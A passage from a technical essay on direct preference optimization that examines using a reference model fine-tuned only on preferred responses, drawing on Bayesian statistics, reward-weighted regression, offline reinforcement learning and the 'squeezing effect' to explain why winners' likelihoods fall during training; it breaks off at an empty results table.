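In real models, a response's total probability can have little to do with its quality. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset scored by GPT-4. The models gave the winner a higher probability than the loser in only about 44% of the pairs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* reports a similar result for Llama-3-8B. Even after preference training with SimPO, which uses no reference model, the loser was more probable in about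 45% of the pairs. Neither test used a reference trained on the winners of the same dataset, but correcting the many rankings that depend on length and wording would take far more than 1 nat.

### A prior built from the evidence

A more general objection to the recipe comes from Bayesian statistics. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior, which is how plausible each possibility was before the data, by a likelihood, which is how well each possibility explains the data, to get the posterior. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference as the prior and the optimal policy as the posterior. With a winners-only reference, the same comparisons shape both the prior and the evidence.

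In strict Bayesian reasoning, repeating an update on the same data changes nothing. *On econometric inference and multiple use of the same data* (2015) explains that once the data are known, their conditional probability is one, so the second posterior equals the first. SFT followed by DPO instead multiplies in the preferences again as if they were new.

Statisticians sometimes estimate a prior from the data, a practice called empirical Bayes. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) explains that this can be incoherent because the conclusion depends both on the data and on how the statistician estimated the prior, and it ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. Similarly, two developers with the same preference pairs and the same β will get different final policies if one ran SFT for one pass and the other for three.

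The usual symptom is overconfidence. *Implications of uniformly distributed, empirically informed priors for phylogeographical model selection* (2014), a paper on statistical methods in evolutionary biology, warns that empirical Bayes posteriors are often too narrow, off-center and the wrong shape. The example shows the same narrowing, since the best response's probability rises from 53% to 64% at β = 1. But the paper also supports the practice on the grounds that counting the data more heavily often moves an estimate closer to the truth.

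Some evidence from neural networks suggests that overcounting can help. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports that image classifiers predicted better with a "cold posterior", a sharpened Bayesian posterior that overcounts the evidence. This is only loosely parallel to using a smaller β. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a cold posterior raises both the prior and the likelihood to a power above one, while tempering changes only the likelihood. A smaller β is like tempering, since it strengthens exp(r(y)/β) and leaves the reference unchanged. These experiments also concerned uncertainty about a network's parameters, not the choice of a response.

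The Bayesian objection to counting the data twice seems weak here. In ordinary statistics, a larger dataset provides stronger evidence, so counting it twice gives false certainty about some fact. In the KL-regularized solution, the developer chooses the strength of the evidence, 1/β, and it is the same whether the rewards came from a thousand pairs or a million. At β = 0.1, the reward already counts ten times as much as at β = 1. There is also no single true response for the policy to be overconfident about. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β, so it gives no basis for calling a multiplier of 10 right and 10.5 wrong.

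The double tilt changes the target distribution, which is a different problem from failing to approximate the right one. A better optimizer would bring the policy closer to the doubly tilted distribution rather than the intended one.

Training the reference on half of the pairs and running DPO on the other half doesn't remove the double tilt either. With enough data, both halves have the same winner distribution and imply the same rewards, so the optimum does not change. The split does stop a careless label from affecting the model twice, once as an SFT target and again as a DPO pair. That could be worthwhile in a small dataset, although it leaves less data for each stage.

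### The same result without a reward

So far the derivation has used the Bradley-Terry model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived an optimum for DPO that requires only the distributions of winners and losers:

π_DPO(y) ∝ (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β) · π_ref(y).

The proof assumes that, for a given prompt, the winner comes from π_w and the loser independently from π_l, and then sets the derivative of the DPO loss to zero. The log of π_w(y)/π_l(y) takes the place of the reward, so the policy favors a response to the extent that it is more common among winners than among losers.

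If the reference is π_w, the formula becomes

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_w(y)^(1 + 1/β) / π_l(y)^(1/β).

The exponent on π_w is now 1 + 1/β, while the exponent on π_l, in the denominator, is still 1/β. The ratio is therefore π_w²/π_l at β = 1 and π_w¹¹/π_l¹⁰ at β = 0.1. The extra power of π_w noticeably changes the first expression but hardly changes the second.

Pan, Cai and colleagues also show that their optimum minimizes

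KL(π‖π_w) − KL(π‖π_l) + β KL(π‖π_ref).

DPO pulls the policy toward the winners, pushes it away from the losers, and holds it near the reference. With a winners-only reference, the anchor also pulls toward the winners, and the expression simplifies to (1 + β) KL(π‖π_w) − KL(π‖π_l), which has no term holding the policy near the source.

If the reference model generated the losers and β = 1, DPO's optimum is exactly π_w, the distribution of winners. Suppose a developer pairs winners from a better model with losers from the model being trained. With the original model as the reference, DPO would teach it to match the better one. If the developer first trains it on the winners, SFT alone reaches π_w in the ideal case, and DPO then moves it past π_w to π_w²/π_l, where π_l is the distribution of losers.

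The independence assumption is wrong for ordinary preference data. When an annotator compares two responses and the loser is excellent, the winner probably is too. In the three-response example, the formula adds 1.75/β to the log-odds of the best response against the worst, but the correct figure is 2/β. With a winners-only reference and β = 1, the formula gives the best response a probability of 60% instead of 64%. The error vanishes for small reward differences, where the formula again gives a total tilt of 1/β + 1/2.

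The assumption is much more reasonable for datasets that take their winners from Qwen 3 32B and their losers from Qwen 3 0.6B. The two models generate their responses independently, and no annotator chooses between them. For these datasets, the theorem probably describes DPO's target better than the Bradley-Terry derivation does.

### Whether a larger β can undo the shift

In the three-response example, the double tilt has nearly the same effect as a smaller β, so a developer who tunes β would mostly correct for it without knowing it exists. With a winners-only reference, raising β from 1 to 1.62 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.174, 0.311 and 0.514. This policy is less than 0.001 nats from the one obtained with the source as the reference and β = 1. To match the source-reference policy at β = 0.1, the developer would need to raise β only to 0.104.

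Developers rarely tune β that finely. Pan, Cai and colleagues put the usual range at 0.03 to 0.1. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried five values from 0.1 to 0.005 on their two SFT models and scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. One model scored highest at β = 0.01. The other scored highest at 0.02, did worse at 0.01 than at 0.1, and degenerated at 0.005. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a DPO variant that gives tokens different weights, also found that standard DPO worked best near 0.02 and got much worse below it.

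DPO is sensitive to β, but to much larger changes than the shift considered here. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 50 to 1/β, while ideal SFT on winners adds about 0.5. That shift would not push a well-chosen β into the range where training fails, and a developer who keeps the default β of 0.1 has little to correct.

This comparison assumes that DPO reaches its optimum, which a short training run may not do. If DPO at β = 0.1 covers only a tenth of the distance in log-odds, it multiplies the reward by about 1 instead of 10, and the coefficient of one half from SFT becomes a third of the total. The choice of reference therefore matters more when DPO has a smaller effect.

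Changing β can reproduce the winners-only result exactly only if SFT on winners shifts log-probabilities in the same direction as DPO. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that the optimal policies for different values of β are all geometric mixtures of the reference and a single aligned model, so in log space they lie on a straight line that starts at the reference. The line from π_0 and the line from π_w coincide only if log(π_w(y)/π_0(y)) rises in proportion to the reward.

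For small reward differences, log 2q(y) is approximately linear in reward, but over larger differences the curve flattens toward the top. In the example, going from reward 0 to 1 adds 0.47 to log 2q(y), but going from 1 to 2 adds only 0.29. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the slope is always between 0 and 1, close to 1 for responses that lose to nearly everything and close to 0 for those that almost always win. SFT on winners is therefore better at removing bad responses than at separating good ones from excellent ones, while DPO's target treats each unit of reward the same. No single β matches both patterns, but the mismatch is bounded. At β = 0.1, the combined slope is between 10 and 11 everywhere, which corresponds to a β between 0.091 and 0.1.

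Raising β also stops working if the developer wants the policy to stay very close to the source. The winners-only model is already about as far from the source as training with β = 2 would move it, and even an infinite β only keeps the policy at that reference. Getting closer to the source would require a negative β, which means training against the annotators' preferences. This limit doesn't matter at the β values people normally use for DPO.

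The more serious problem is that a real reference differs from π_w, and β controls only how far the policy moves from the reference. During SFT, the model may have memorized particular answers or copied habits of the source models that annotators did not care about. Raising β would hold the policy closer to these features, and lowering it would remove them only if the preference pairs penalized them. A developer who suspects this problem has to change the SFT stage, for example by making fewer passes through the winners.

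## What reinforcement learning research found about imitating only successes

Reinforcement learning researchers were improving policies by training them to imitate their own successes long before DPO. The classic method is reward-weighted regression, which goes back to Dayan and Hinton (1997) and Peters and Schaal (2007), who used it for robot control. SFT on preferred responses amounts to one round of this method, so much of what researchers have learned about it also applies to a reference policy built only from those responses.

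### Reward-weighted regression

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right one always does. A policy that pulls each lever equally often succeeds 75% of the time.

To improve this policy, sample many pulls from it and record the reward of each one. Then weight each pull by its reward, fit a new policy to the weighted pulls by maximum likelihood, and start again with samples from the new policy. With unlimited data, one round gives

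π_new(y) = π_0(y) R(y) / E[R],

where R(y) is the average reward of y, which must not be negative, and E[R] is the average under the old policy.

Each payout here is either zero or one, so the weighting drops the failed pulls and counts all the successful ones equally. Two-thirds of the successes come from the right lever, so the new policy pulls it two-thirds of the time and succeeds 83% of the time. A second round raises these figures to 80% and 90%, and after ten rounds the policy pulls the left lever about once in a thousand tries.

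Preference pairs also provide weights, one for the winner and zero for the loser. R(y) is then the average win probability q(y), which has a mean of one half, so one round gives the winner distribution, π_0(y) · 2q(y).

### Why copying successes raises the success rate

The usual justification is a lower bound on expected reward. Let u(y) = π(y)/π_0(y) be the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the source. As long as the source can produce everything the new policy produces,

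E_π[R] = E_(π_0)[u R].

For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only when u = 1. Since R is never negative,

E_π[R] ≥ E_(π_0)[R (1 + log u)] = E_(π_0)[R log π] + C,

where C does not depend on π. The term with log π is the objective of reward-weighted regression. With weights of zero and one, it is the SFT objective on successes, multiplied by a constant. SFT on successes therefore maximizes a lower bound on the success rate.

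When the new policy equals the source, the bound equals the true success rate. Training raises the bound from there, and the true rate can't be below the bound, so the policy that maximizes the bound succeeds at least as often as the source. One pass of SFT on winners is an improvement step of this kind if it reaches its optimum.

The bound is exact only where the policy gives each rewarded response the same probability as the source does. In the lever example, it soon becomes far too low:

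| How often the policy pulls the right lever | True success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the source) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 67% (SFT on successes) | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 90% | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 99% | 0.995 | 0.114 |

The left lever sometimes pays out, so a third of the training examples are left pulls. Avoiding that lever would be better, but the loss heavily penalizes a policy that almost never pulls it. SFT therefore ends up pulling the other lever only two-thirds of the time.

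Imitating successes improves on the policy that generated the data, which may not be the model being trained. If a model that already pulls the right lever 90% of the time trains to convergence on successes from the 50% policy, its success rate falls from 95% to 83%. A developer who fine-tunes a strong recent model on the preferred responses from an old dataset runs the same risk.

### How much one round can gain

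The exact gain depends on how much success rates vary between responses. For a single decision, the new success rate is

E[R] + Var(R)/E[R],

with the mean and variance taken over responses from the source. Zhang and Ranganath's win-rate formula, 1/2 + 2 Var(q), is the special case in which R is the win probability and its mean is one half.

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves a more general version for sequences of decisions. At every step, three quantities are equal: the relative gain from choosing the next action as the successful attempts did, the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old one, and the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the success rates to their mean. The χ² divergence, which is the variance of u under the source, is another measure of how far the policy has moved.

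Exact training on successes therefore cannot make the policy worse than the source, but it can improve it very little. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. A policy that initially chooses each half the time improves its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. With enough data, one could easily identify the better option and always choose it.

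Developers can also use the identity to estimate the gain without new labels, since they can calculate the χ² divergence from the two models' probabilities. However, one of those models is the source, which developers who use the winners-only recipe usually have to approximate.

These results assume that training reaches its target, but Russo also bounds the effect of imperfect training. For text generation, the success rate differs from its ideal value by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess training loss per response, in nats, measured on the full distribution of successes. With errorless annotators and many possible responses, SFT on winners gains at most one-sixth in win rate, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if Δ is below 0.056. For a 100-token response, that is less than 0.001 nats per token, which seems unrealistic. But the bound describes the worst case, and most errors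 in imitating a response probably have little to do with whether annotators would like it. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiment, SFT on winners came close to its predicted win rate.

### What more rounds would do

Reward-weighted regression normally repeats the process with new samples. The policy then approaches the best one possible using only the source's actions, as in the repeated selection that Ferbach and colleagues studied. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove this for sequences of decisions, and for single decisions they also bound the number of rounds needed. Suppose the best response always succeeds but starts with a one-in-a-thousand probability, while every other response succeeds half the time. The first round only doubles the best response's probability, but 17 rounds are enough to bring the success rate within 0.01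 of the maximum.

These results assume that rewards stay the same between rounds. A response's win probability depends on the response it is compared with, so it changes if each new pair comes from the latest policy.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, studied what happens when training collects a new batch before it has finished fitting the current one. Their algorithm takes S gradient steps on samples from one version of the policy, then samples from the updated version. With S = 1 it is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a large S it is close to repeated SFT on weighted samples. The two methods start in the same direction because, as Russo shows, the first gradient step of SFT on successes differs from a REINFORCE step only in size if the model being trained generated the data.

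Wang and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges to the best action for any fixed S, as long as it keeps collecting new samples. The remaining gap in reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of gradient steps. S affects only how long the policy takes to reach this rate.

Reusing old samples can even help. If the best action is initially very rare, REINFORCE tends to move toward the second-best action and make the best one rarer still. In one simulation, the best action had a reward of 1 and the next best 0.7, and REINFORCE stayed about 0.3 below the maximum for a long time. With S = 512, the policy improved steadily and almost reached the maximum. Fitting the reward-weighted distribution closely enough always raises the best action's probability, because it has the largest weight.

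The theory assumes a fixed set of actions and unlimited samples, a much simpler setting than training a language model. Still, it suggests that the winners-only recipe falls short of the optimum because it never collects a second batch. Taking many gradient steps on the same winners does not seem to be a problem in itself when data are plentiful.

### Getting more from the same successes

Training a model only on successes doesn't show it whether an action is common because it works or because the source often tried it. Qin and Springenberg describe this as a failure to use knowledge from failures. But if we know how likely the source was to choose each action, we can infer which actions succeed more often. The right lever accounts for half of all pulls and two-thirds of the successes, so it must succeed more often than the left.

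Their method, importance-weighted SFT, uses this information. It introduces another distribution, g, and applies the earlier inequality to π/g instead of π/π_0. The result is

E_π[R] ≥ E_(π_0)[(g/π_0) R log π] + a term that does not depend on π.

The bound is now exact when π equals g. In practice, g is a slightly older copy of the policy being trained, so it stays close to the policy and the bound stays fairly tight. Each success gets more weight if the policy has become more likely to produce it. This has roughly the same effect as another round of sampling, but without new data. In the lever example, the policy learns to pull the right lever every time.

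The weights can become extreme for long responses. If g gives each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times the probability that π_0 does, the response's weight is about 13,800. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth the weights, which keeps training stable but loosens the bound.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected examples of mathematical and scientific reasoning. The resulting model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data. It also scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (64.1% compared with 60.6%), and on MATH500 (94.8% compared with 94.4%). The AIME difference is three questions out of 30, and most of the baseline scores came from an earlier paper, not from matched training runs.

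As in the winners-only recipe, Qin and Springenberg did not have the model that wrote their reasoning examples. They used Qwen itself as π_0, so the bound no longer strictly applies. For other cases, they suggest approximating the source model by supervised training on the full, unfiltered dataset. With preference pairs, this would be SFT on both winners and losers.

A tighter bound doesn't always improve training. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes a related method that weights tokens by their probability under the current model. The method has a provably tighter bound than ordinary SFT, but it is unstable on some tasks.

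### Experiments with fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning is a closer experimental parallel to public preference data. The algorithm must learn a policy from a fixed record of past behavior and rewards, without trying anything new. Behavioral cloning is supervised training on the recorded actions, and cloning only the best attempts is a form of filtered imitation.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict actions from past events and a desired total reward. At test time, they set the desired reward high. To check whether the network was just copying the best part of its data, they also trained networks to imitate only the best 10%, 25% and 40% of the data, ranked by each attempt's total reward. The tasks included controlling simulated robots from D4RL, a benchmark on which an expert scores 100.

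The table compares cloning with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline method that learns cautious estimates of the reward each action will lead to. The first three rows come from Chen and colleagues and the others from Qin and Springenberg, so comparisons are safest within a row.

| Data and robot | Clone everything | Clone the best 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy, HalfCheetah | 43.1 | 42.9 | 44.4 |
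| One mediocre policy, Hopper | 63.9 | 65.9 | 58.0 |
| One mediocre policy, Walker | 77.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| A policy's whole training history, HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 40.6 | 45.5 |
| A policy's whole training history, Hopper | 18.1 | 75.9 | 95.0 |
| A policy's whole training history, Walker | 26.0 | 62.5 | 77.2 |

Filtering made almost no difference when all the data came from one mediocre policy. It helped much more when the data included both early failures and later successes, although CQL did even better. This fits Russo's result that the gain depends on variation in success rates. Two responses sampled from the same language model resemble the single-policy data, while winners from a large model and losers from a small one resemble the mixed data. Keeping one response from every pair is also a much weaker filter than keeping the best 10%.

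Filtering can also remove too much. In a simulated kitchen task where all of Qin and Springenberg's demonstrations succeeded, a robot that cloned the whole set scored 62.5, but one that cloned only the best 5% scored 28.9. Training first on a larger, less successful set raised the 5% robot's score to 45.6. Chen and colleagues point out that the only way to find the best cutoff is to test the resulting policies. A winners-only reference always keeps half the examples, so it discards fewer than a 5% cutoff does, but the loss could still matter in a small dataset.

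Russo describes *RvS*, by Emmons and colleagues (2021), as part of a line of work that extended this approach from total reward to more general kinds of success and goals. These methods often performed well, and other researchers tried to work out when they would do poorly.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared guarantees for the two approaches. Cloning copies the mistakes in its data, so some error remains however much data it has. The error bound for offline reinforcement learning falls to zero with more data, provided the data cover what the best policy would do. If the data come from a perfect expert and the task has no special structure, neither approach has an advantage.

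They found that offline reinforcement learning does better than cloning when rewards come only at the end, when few moments require a precise action, or when the data are noisy and the task is long. With enough noise, it could do better than cloning an expert. They tested these predictions on grid worlds, mazes, robot manipulation and Atari games. Their overall conclusion held when they used rewards to improve cloning.

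Results from other experiments are less clear. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers For Offline Reinforcement Learning?* reports that behavioral cloning and Decision Transformer become preferable to CQL as tasks get longer, or when the data come from human demonstrators. The advantage on long tasks evidently depends on the data and the algorithm.

A single-turn response can count as one decision, so the results about long tasks would not apply. But Kumar and colleagues cite a proof that a cautious offline method can outperform cloning even for single decisions. The rejected responses therefore contain useful information in principle, which is left out of SFT on preferred responses only but used in DPO.

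### Lucky successes

An attempt can succeed by luck, which imitation can't reproduce. Russo illustrates this with 100 levers that pay between zero and one. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to zero or one. Counting only fairly high payouts as successes helps a policy find the reliable lever. But if the cutoff is too high, most successes come from lucky pulls of the erratic levers, and training on those successes makes the policy worse.

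Text generation avoids one common source of luck, because adding a particular token to a text always produces the same longer text, whereas a robot can take the same action twice and end up in different places. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, studies methods like Decision Transformer that learn which actions lead to a chosen total reward. These methods can find the best policy if actions have predictable effects, but even a little randomness can make the policy they learn much worse.

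Annotators are still unpredictable and sometimes prefer a poor response, but this does less harm than one might expect. Russo shows that if each attempt passes at random with probability equal to its true reward, training on the passes still improves the true reward. Over many comparisons, lucky wins are part of q(y). Keeping only responses with extreme scores from a noisy judge is riskier, since an extreme score may reflect the judge's error more than the response's quality.

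Luck could also affect which responses are preferred when the source doesn't know the facts. Suppose it often guesses the dates of obscure battles, and annotators prefer a correct date to an admission of ignorance. The preferred responses will then include some lucky guesses. A model trained on them may learn those dates, but on new questions it may sound certain without knowing the answer.

### Partial successes and mixed goals

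Imitating whole attempts makes it hard to combine their good parts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned methods cannot combine them in general, even with infinite data. Suppose one response to a mathematics problem has a clear explanation and a wrong answer, while another has a muddled explanation and the right answer. If the second is preferred, SFT makes its muddled explanation more likely and does not train on the clear one. DPO doesn't solve this problem, because it compares complete responses.

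Another failure occurs when one dataset serves several goals. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) studied methods that label each attempt with whatever goal it happened to reach, then train a policy to imitate the attempts that reached a given goal. They showed that this training first averages the behavior from all the goals, then reweights it toward the chosen one. The reweighting always improves the policy, but the averaging can harm it by more. In a simple two-goal example, the policy was about 13% worse than before.

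The problem was worse when the data were less balanced. Eysenbach and colleagues designed a correction that removes the averaging. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, it improved the median result by only 3%. The improvement was 149% when they made some actions much more common than others, and 62% when they did the same with goals.

They also proved that improvement is guaranteed if all the data come from pursuing a single goal. Ordinary preference data are close to this case, because nobody relabels a failed answer to one prompt as a successful answer to another. But annotators may still apply different criteria to the same prompt. Suppose half of them judge only helpfulness, with average win probability q_1, and half judge only caution, with q_2. SFT on the pooled winners changes the win rate for helpfulness by

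Var(q_1) + Cov(q_1, q_2).

If helpfulness and caution conflict and annotators apply caution more consistently, this can be negative. The preferred responses are then better than the source on average by the combined standard, but less helpful.

### When the imitator becomes a reference

Slow progress is a weakness in these studies because the imitator is usually the finished policy, but it can be an advantage in a reference. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that removing negative examples from training prevents the severe failures they can cause, but also keeps the policy closer to the source of its data and limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. Staying close would suit a developer who wants the KL anchor to represent that source.

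Methods that make imitation more effective could therefore make the reference worse. In the lever example, a policy trained with ordinary SFT on successes still pulls the left lever a third of the time, while one trained to the limit with importance-weighted SFT never does. If the second policy became the reference, KL-regularized training could not make it pull the left lever again, even if later preferences showed that the left lever was sometimes the better choice.

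## Why winners become less likely in later preference training

DPO should make winners more likely and losers less likely. In many training runs both become less likely, but the loss still improves because the losers' probabilities fall faster. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) explains that the loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so driving the loser's toward zero is enough to minimize it, whatever happens to the winner's. Suppose the reference gives the winner a probability of 0.4 and the loser 0.1. If training lowers these to 0.2 and 0.01, the winner is half as likely as before, but the ratio has risen from 4 to 20. The combined probability of all other responses has risen from 0.5 to 0.79.

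So the loss allows the winners to fall. With a winners-only reference, there is also an argument that on average they have to.

### Why a well-fitted reference leaves no room to rise

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *From r to Q*, a follow-up to the original DPO paper. They average the implicit reward over responses from the reference model:

E_(y∼π_ref)[β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))] = −β KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

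This average is a KL divergence with the fraction inside the logarithm inverted, which flips its sign. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the average starts at zero. A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the policy makes the average negative.

If the reference fits the winners perfectly, averaging over its responses is the same as averaging over the winners. Dividing by β gives

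E_(y∼π_w)[log(π_θ(y)/π_w(y))] = −KL(π_w‖π_θ).

SFT on winners trains the model to maximize their average log-probability. If it reaches that maximum, any later change to the model can only lower the average.

Winners become less likely on average, but individual winners can still become more likely. In the three-response example, DPO with β = 1 and a winners-only reference raises the log-probability of the best response by 0.74 and lowers that of the worst by 1.26. The worst response makes up 35% of the winners, so the winners' average log-probability falls by 0.31 nats. This fall is an improvement because it comes from the worst response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a matching rule for single training steps, in which DPO makes a response more likely when its true win probability is higher than the one the current policy implies.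 A response that usually loses should therefore become less likely even if it won once.

The derivation assumes that the average is over the whole winner distribution and that the reference fits this distribution. Dropping the second assumption gives a more general identity:

E_(y∼π_w)[log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))] = KL(π_w‖π_ref) − KL(π_w‖π_θ).

The first term on the right measures how badly the reference fits the winners, and it is also the most that their average log-probability can rise. A pretrained model that has never acted as an assistant fits them badly, so their log-probability can rise a lot. It can't rise at all from a perfect winners-only reference, and even from the source policy it can rise by at most 0.193 nats in the ideal case.

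For the three-response example, the table gives the change in the winners' average log-probability, in nats, when DPO reaches its optimum:

| β | Source as reference | Winners-only reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | −8.90 | −9.32 |

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the best response almost every time, while 70% of the winners are one of the other two responses, so the winners have to become much less likely whichever reference the developer uses. The winners-only reference accounts for about three-quarters of the drop in their likelihood at β = 1 and less than 5% at β = 0.1.

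SFT often stops after one or two passes through the data, when more SFT would still make the training winners more likely, so DPO can make them more likely too. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a DPO run in which the winners' average log-probability rose, although some non-preferred outputs that were already likely after SFT also became more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) therefore overstates the argument when it summarizes it as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the preferred response.

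### The test with and without SFT

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested their prediction with Pythia-2.8B and a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both winners and losers fell during DPO, while the gap between them grew. When they skipped SFT, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the winners' average stayed above zero. They found something similar with Contrastive Preference Learning, a related method, on a robot bin-picking task, where the implicit rewards rose without SFT.

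These results fit the prediction, but the experiment only compares SFT with no SFT and doesn't include a reference trained on both winners and losers. Such a reference would fit the winners almost as well as a winners-only model does, so the general identity predicts nearly the same fall in their likelihood. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fitting the reference to the data matters, but weak evidence that leaving out the losers matters.

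Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also warn that DPO from a winners-only reference lowers the likelihood of all the data in favor of "extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting. If the winners and losers both become less likely, the probability has to go to responses that are in neither group, and annotators may never have judged anything like them. (Some studies of overoptimization plot win rates against this same log-ratio.)

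*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni et al., 2025) gives a small example. Three responses have reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only preference pair says that the first beats the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has zero DPO loss, even though it makes the winner less likely and moves probability to the third response, which isn't in any pair. In the ideal theory this can't happen by accident, because enough comparisons cover every response. With one pair per prompt, where the probability goes depends on how the model generalizes.

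### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) proposes a mechanism that would explain why winners become less likely, called the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of a response that is already unlikely, probability moves to whatever was already most likely under the model.

This effect comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. When a training step of size η pushes down the log-probability of a losing token, it lowers that token's score by η times one minus its probability, and raises each other token's score by η times that token's own probability. The most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase, and because softmax exponentiates the scores, its probability can grow while the probabilities of all the others fall.

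The table shows one step with η = 1. The losing token is very unlikely in the first case and fairly likely in the second.

| Token | Unlikely loser, before | After | Likely loser, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.48 | 0.690 |
| Winner | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.09 | 0.088 |
| Another token | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.03 | 0.027 |
| Loser | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.195 |

The unlikely loser starts with a probability below 0.01, but the favorite's probability rises by 0.09. Most of that increase comes from the winner, which loses over 40% of its probability even though nothing pushed it down directly. When the loser is likely, its own probability falls by about 0.2 and the winner's barely changes.

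The table leaves out DPO's upward push on the winner. If the upward and downward pushes follow exactly the same text, their side effects on other tokens cancel and the winner rises. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's doctoral thesis (2025), discusses this objection. Once two responses to the same prompt diverge, the pushes apply to different contexts, so they cancel less and the squeeze can build up over a long response. Ren checked this with a toy model that had a 16-token vocabulary and was trained on random sequences. Training on positive sequences alone flattened the model's predictions, but adding negative sequences of the same length made them more concentrated on a few tokens.

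Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback. They tracked the winners, the losers, paraphrases of both and various unrelated texts, and none of these became more likely during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, they identified the most probable next token at every position in each winner, given the preceding part of the winner. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the winners themselves from −130 to −90. Strung together, the most probable tokens need not form a sensible response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference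 training.

### What SFT on winners contributes to the squeeze

Ren and Sutherland found that during SFT on winners, the losers first became slightly more likely, then less likely. The early rise agrees with the ORPO experiment, in which SFT on winners also made the losers more likely. After longer SFT, the losers are less likely and DPO's squeezing effect is stronger. Ren and Sutherland report that the winners' decline during DPO was worse when they ran SFT for longer first.

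DPO's equal initial weights do little to prevent this, because they also apply to pairs in which SFT has already made the loser very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes the problem to these "easy negatives". It argues that the squeeze comes from a poorly controlled downward push on losers and is not an inherent flaw of preference training.

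Ideal SFT on winners would hardly cause the problem. In the three-response example, it lowers the average log-probability of the losers by only 0.15 nats. The losers must be unlikely for some other reason. For example, the model may have memorized particular winners, or a different model may have written the responses and SFT taught the new model to imitate only the winners. A winners-only reference was meant for the second situation, but it probably does more harm there.

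The squeeze also lowers winners only where they are not the model's most likely output. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this, perhaps unintentionally, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a toy classifier on one of three classes to imitate SFT, then lowered the probability of a second class. The probability of the third class fell too, and only the first class gained. By this logic, winners might not become less likely if the model had memorized them completely. But real SFT rarely makes every token of a winner the model's most likely choice, and the finding that longer SFT makes the decline worse suggests that this protection is usually weak.

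Luo and colleagues trace the squeeze to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and modify the training step to limit movement along them. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, their method made winners more likely, slowed the drop in the losers' probability, and stopped the model's most confident responses from becoming more likely. The optimizer therefore affects how much probability winners lose, even if the reference stays the same.

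### SFT on both responses

If losers cause trouble because SFT has left them unlikely, one remedy is to include them in SFT. Ren and Sutherland tried this. They trained one model on winners only and another on both responses in each pair, for two passes each, and then ran identical DPO on both models. ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared the responses. The table gives the win rate of the model whose SFT had included losers:

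| Passes of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
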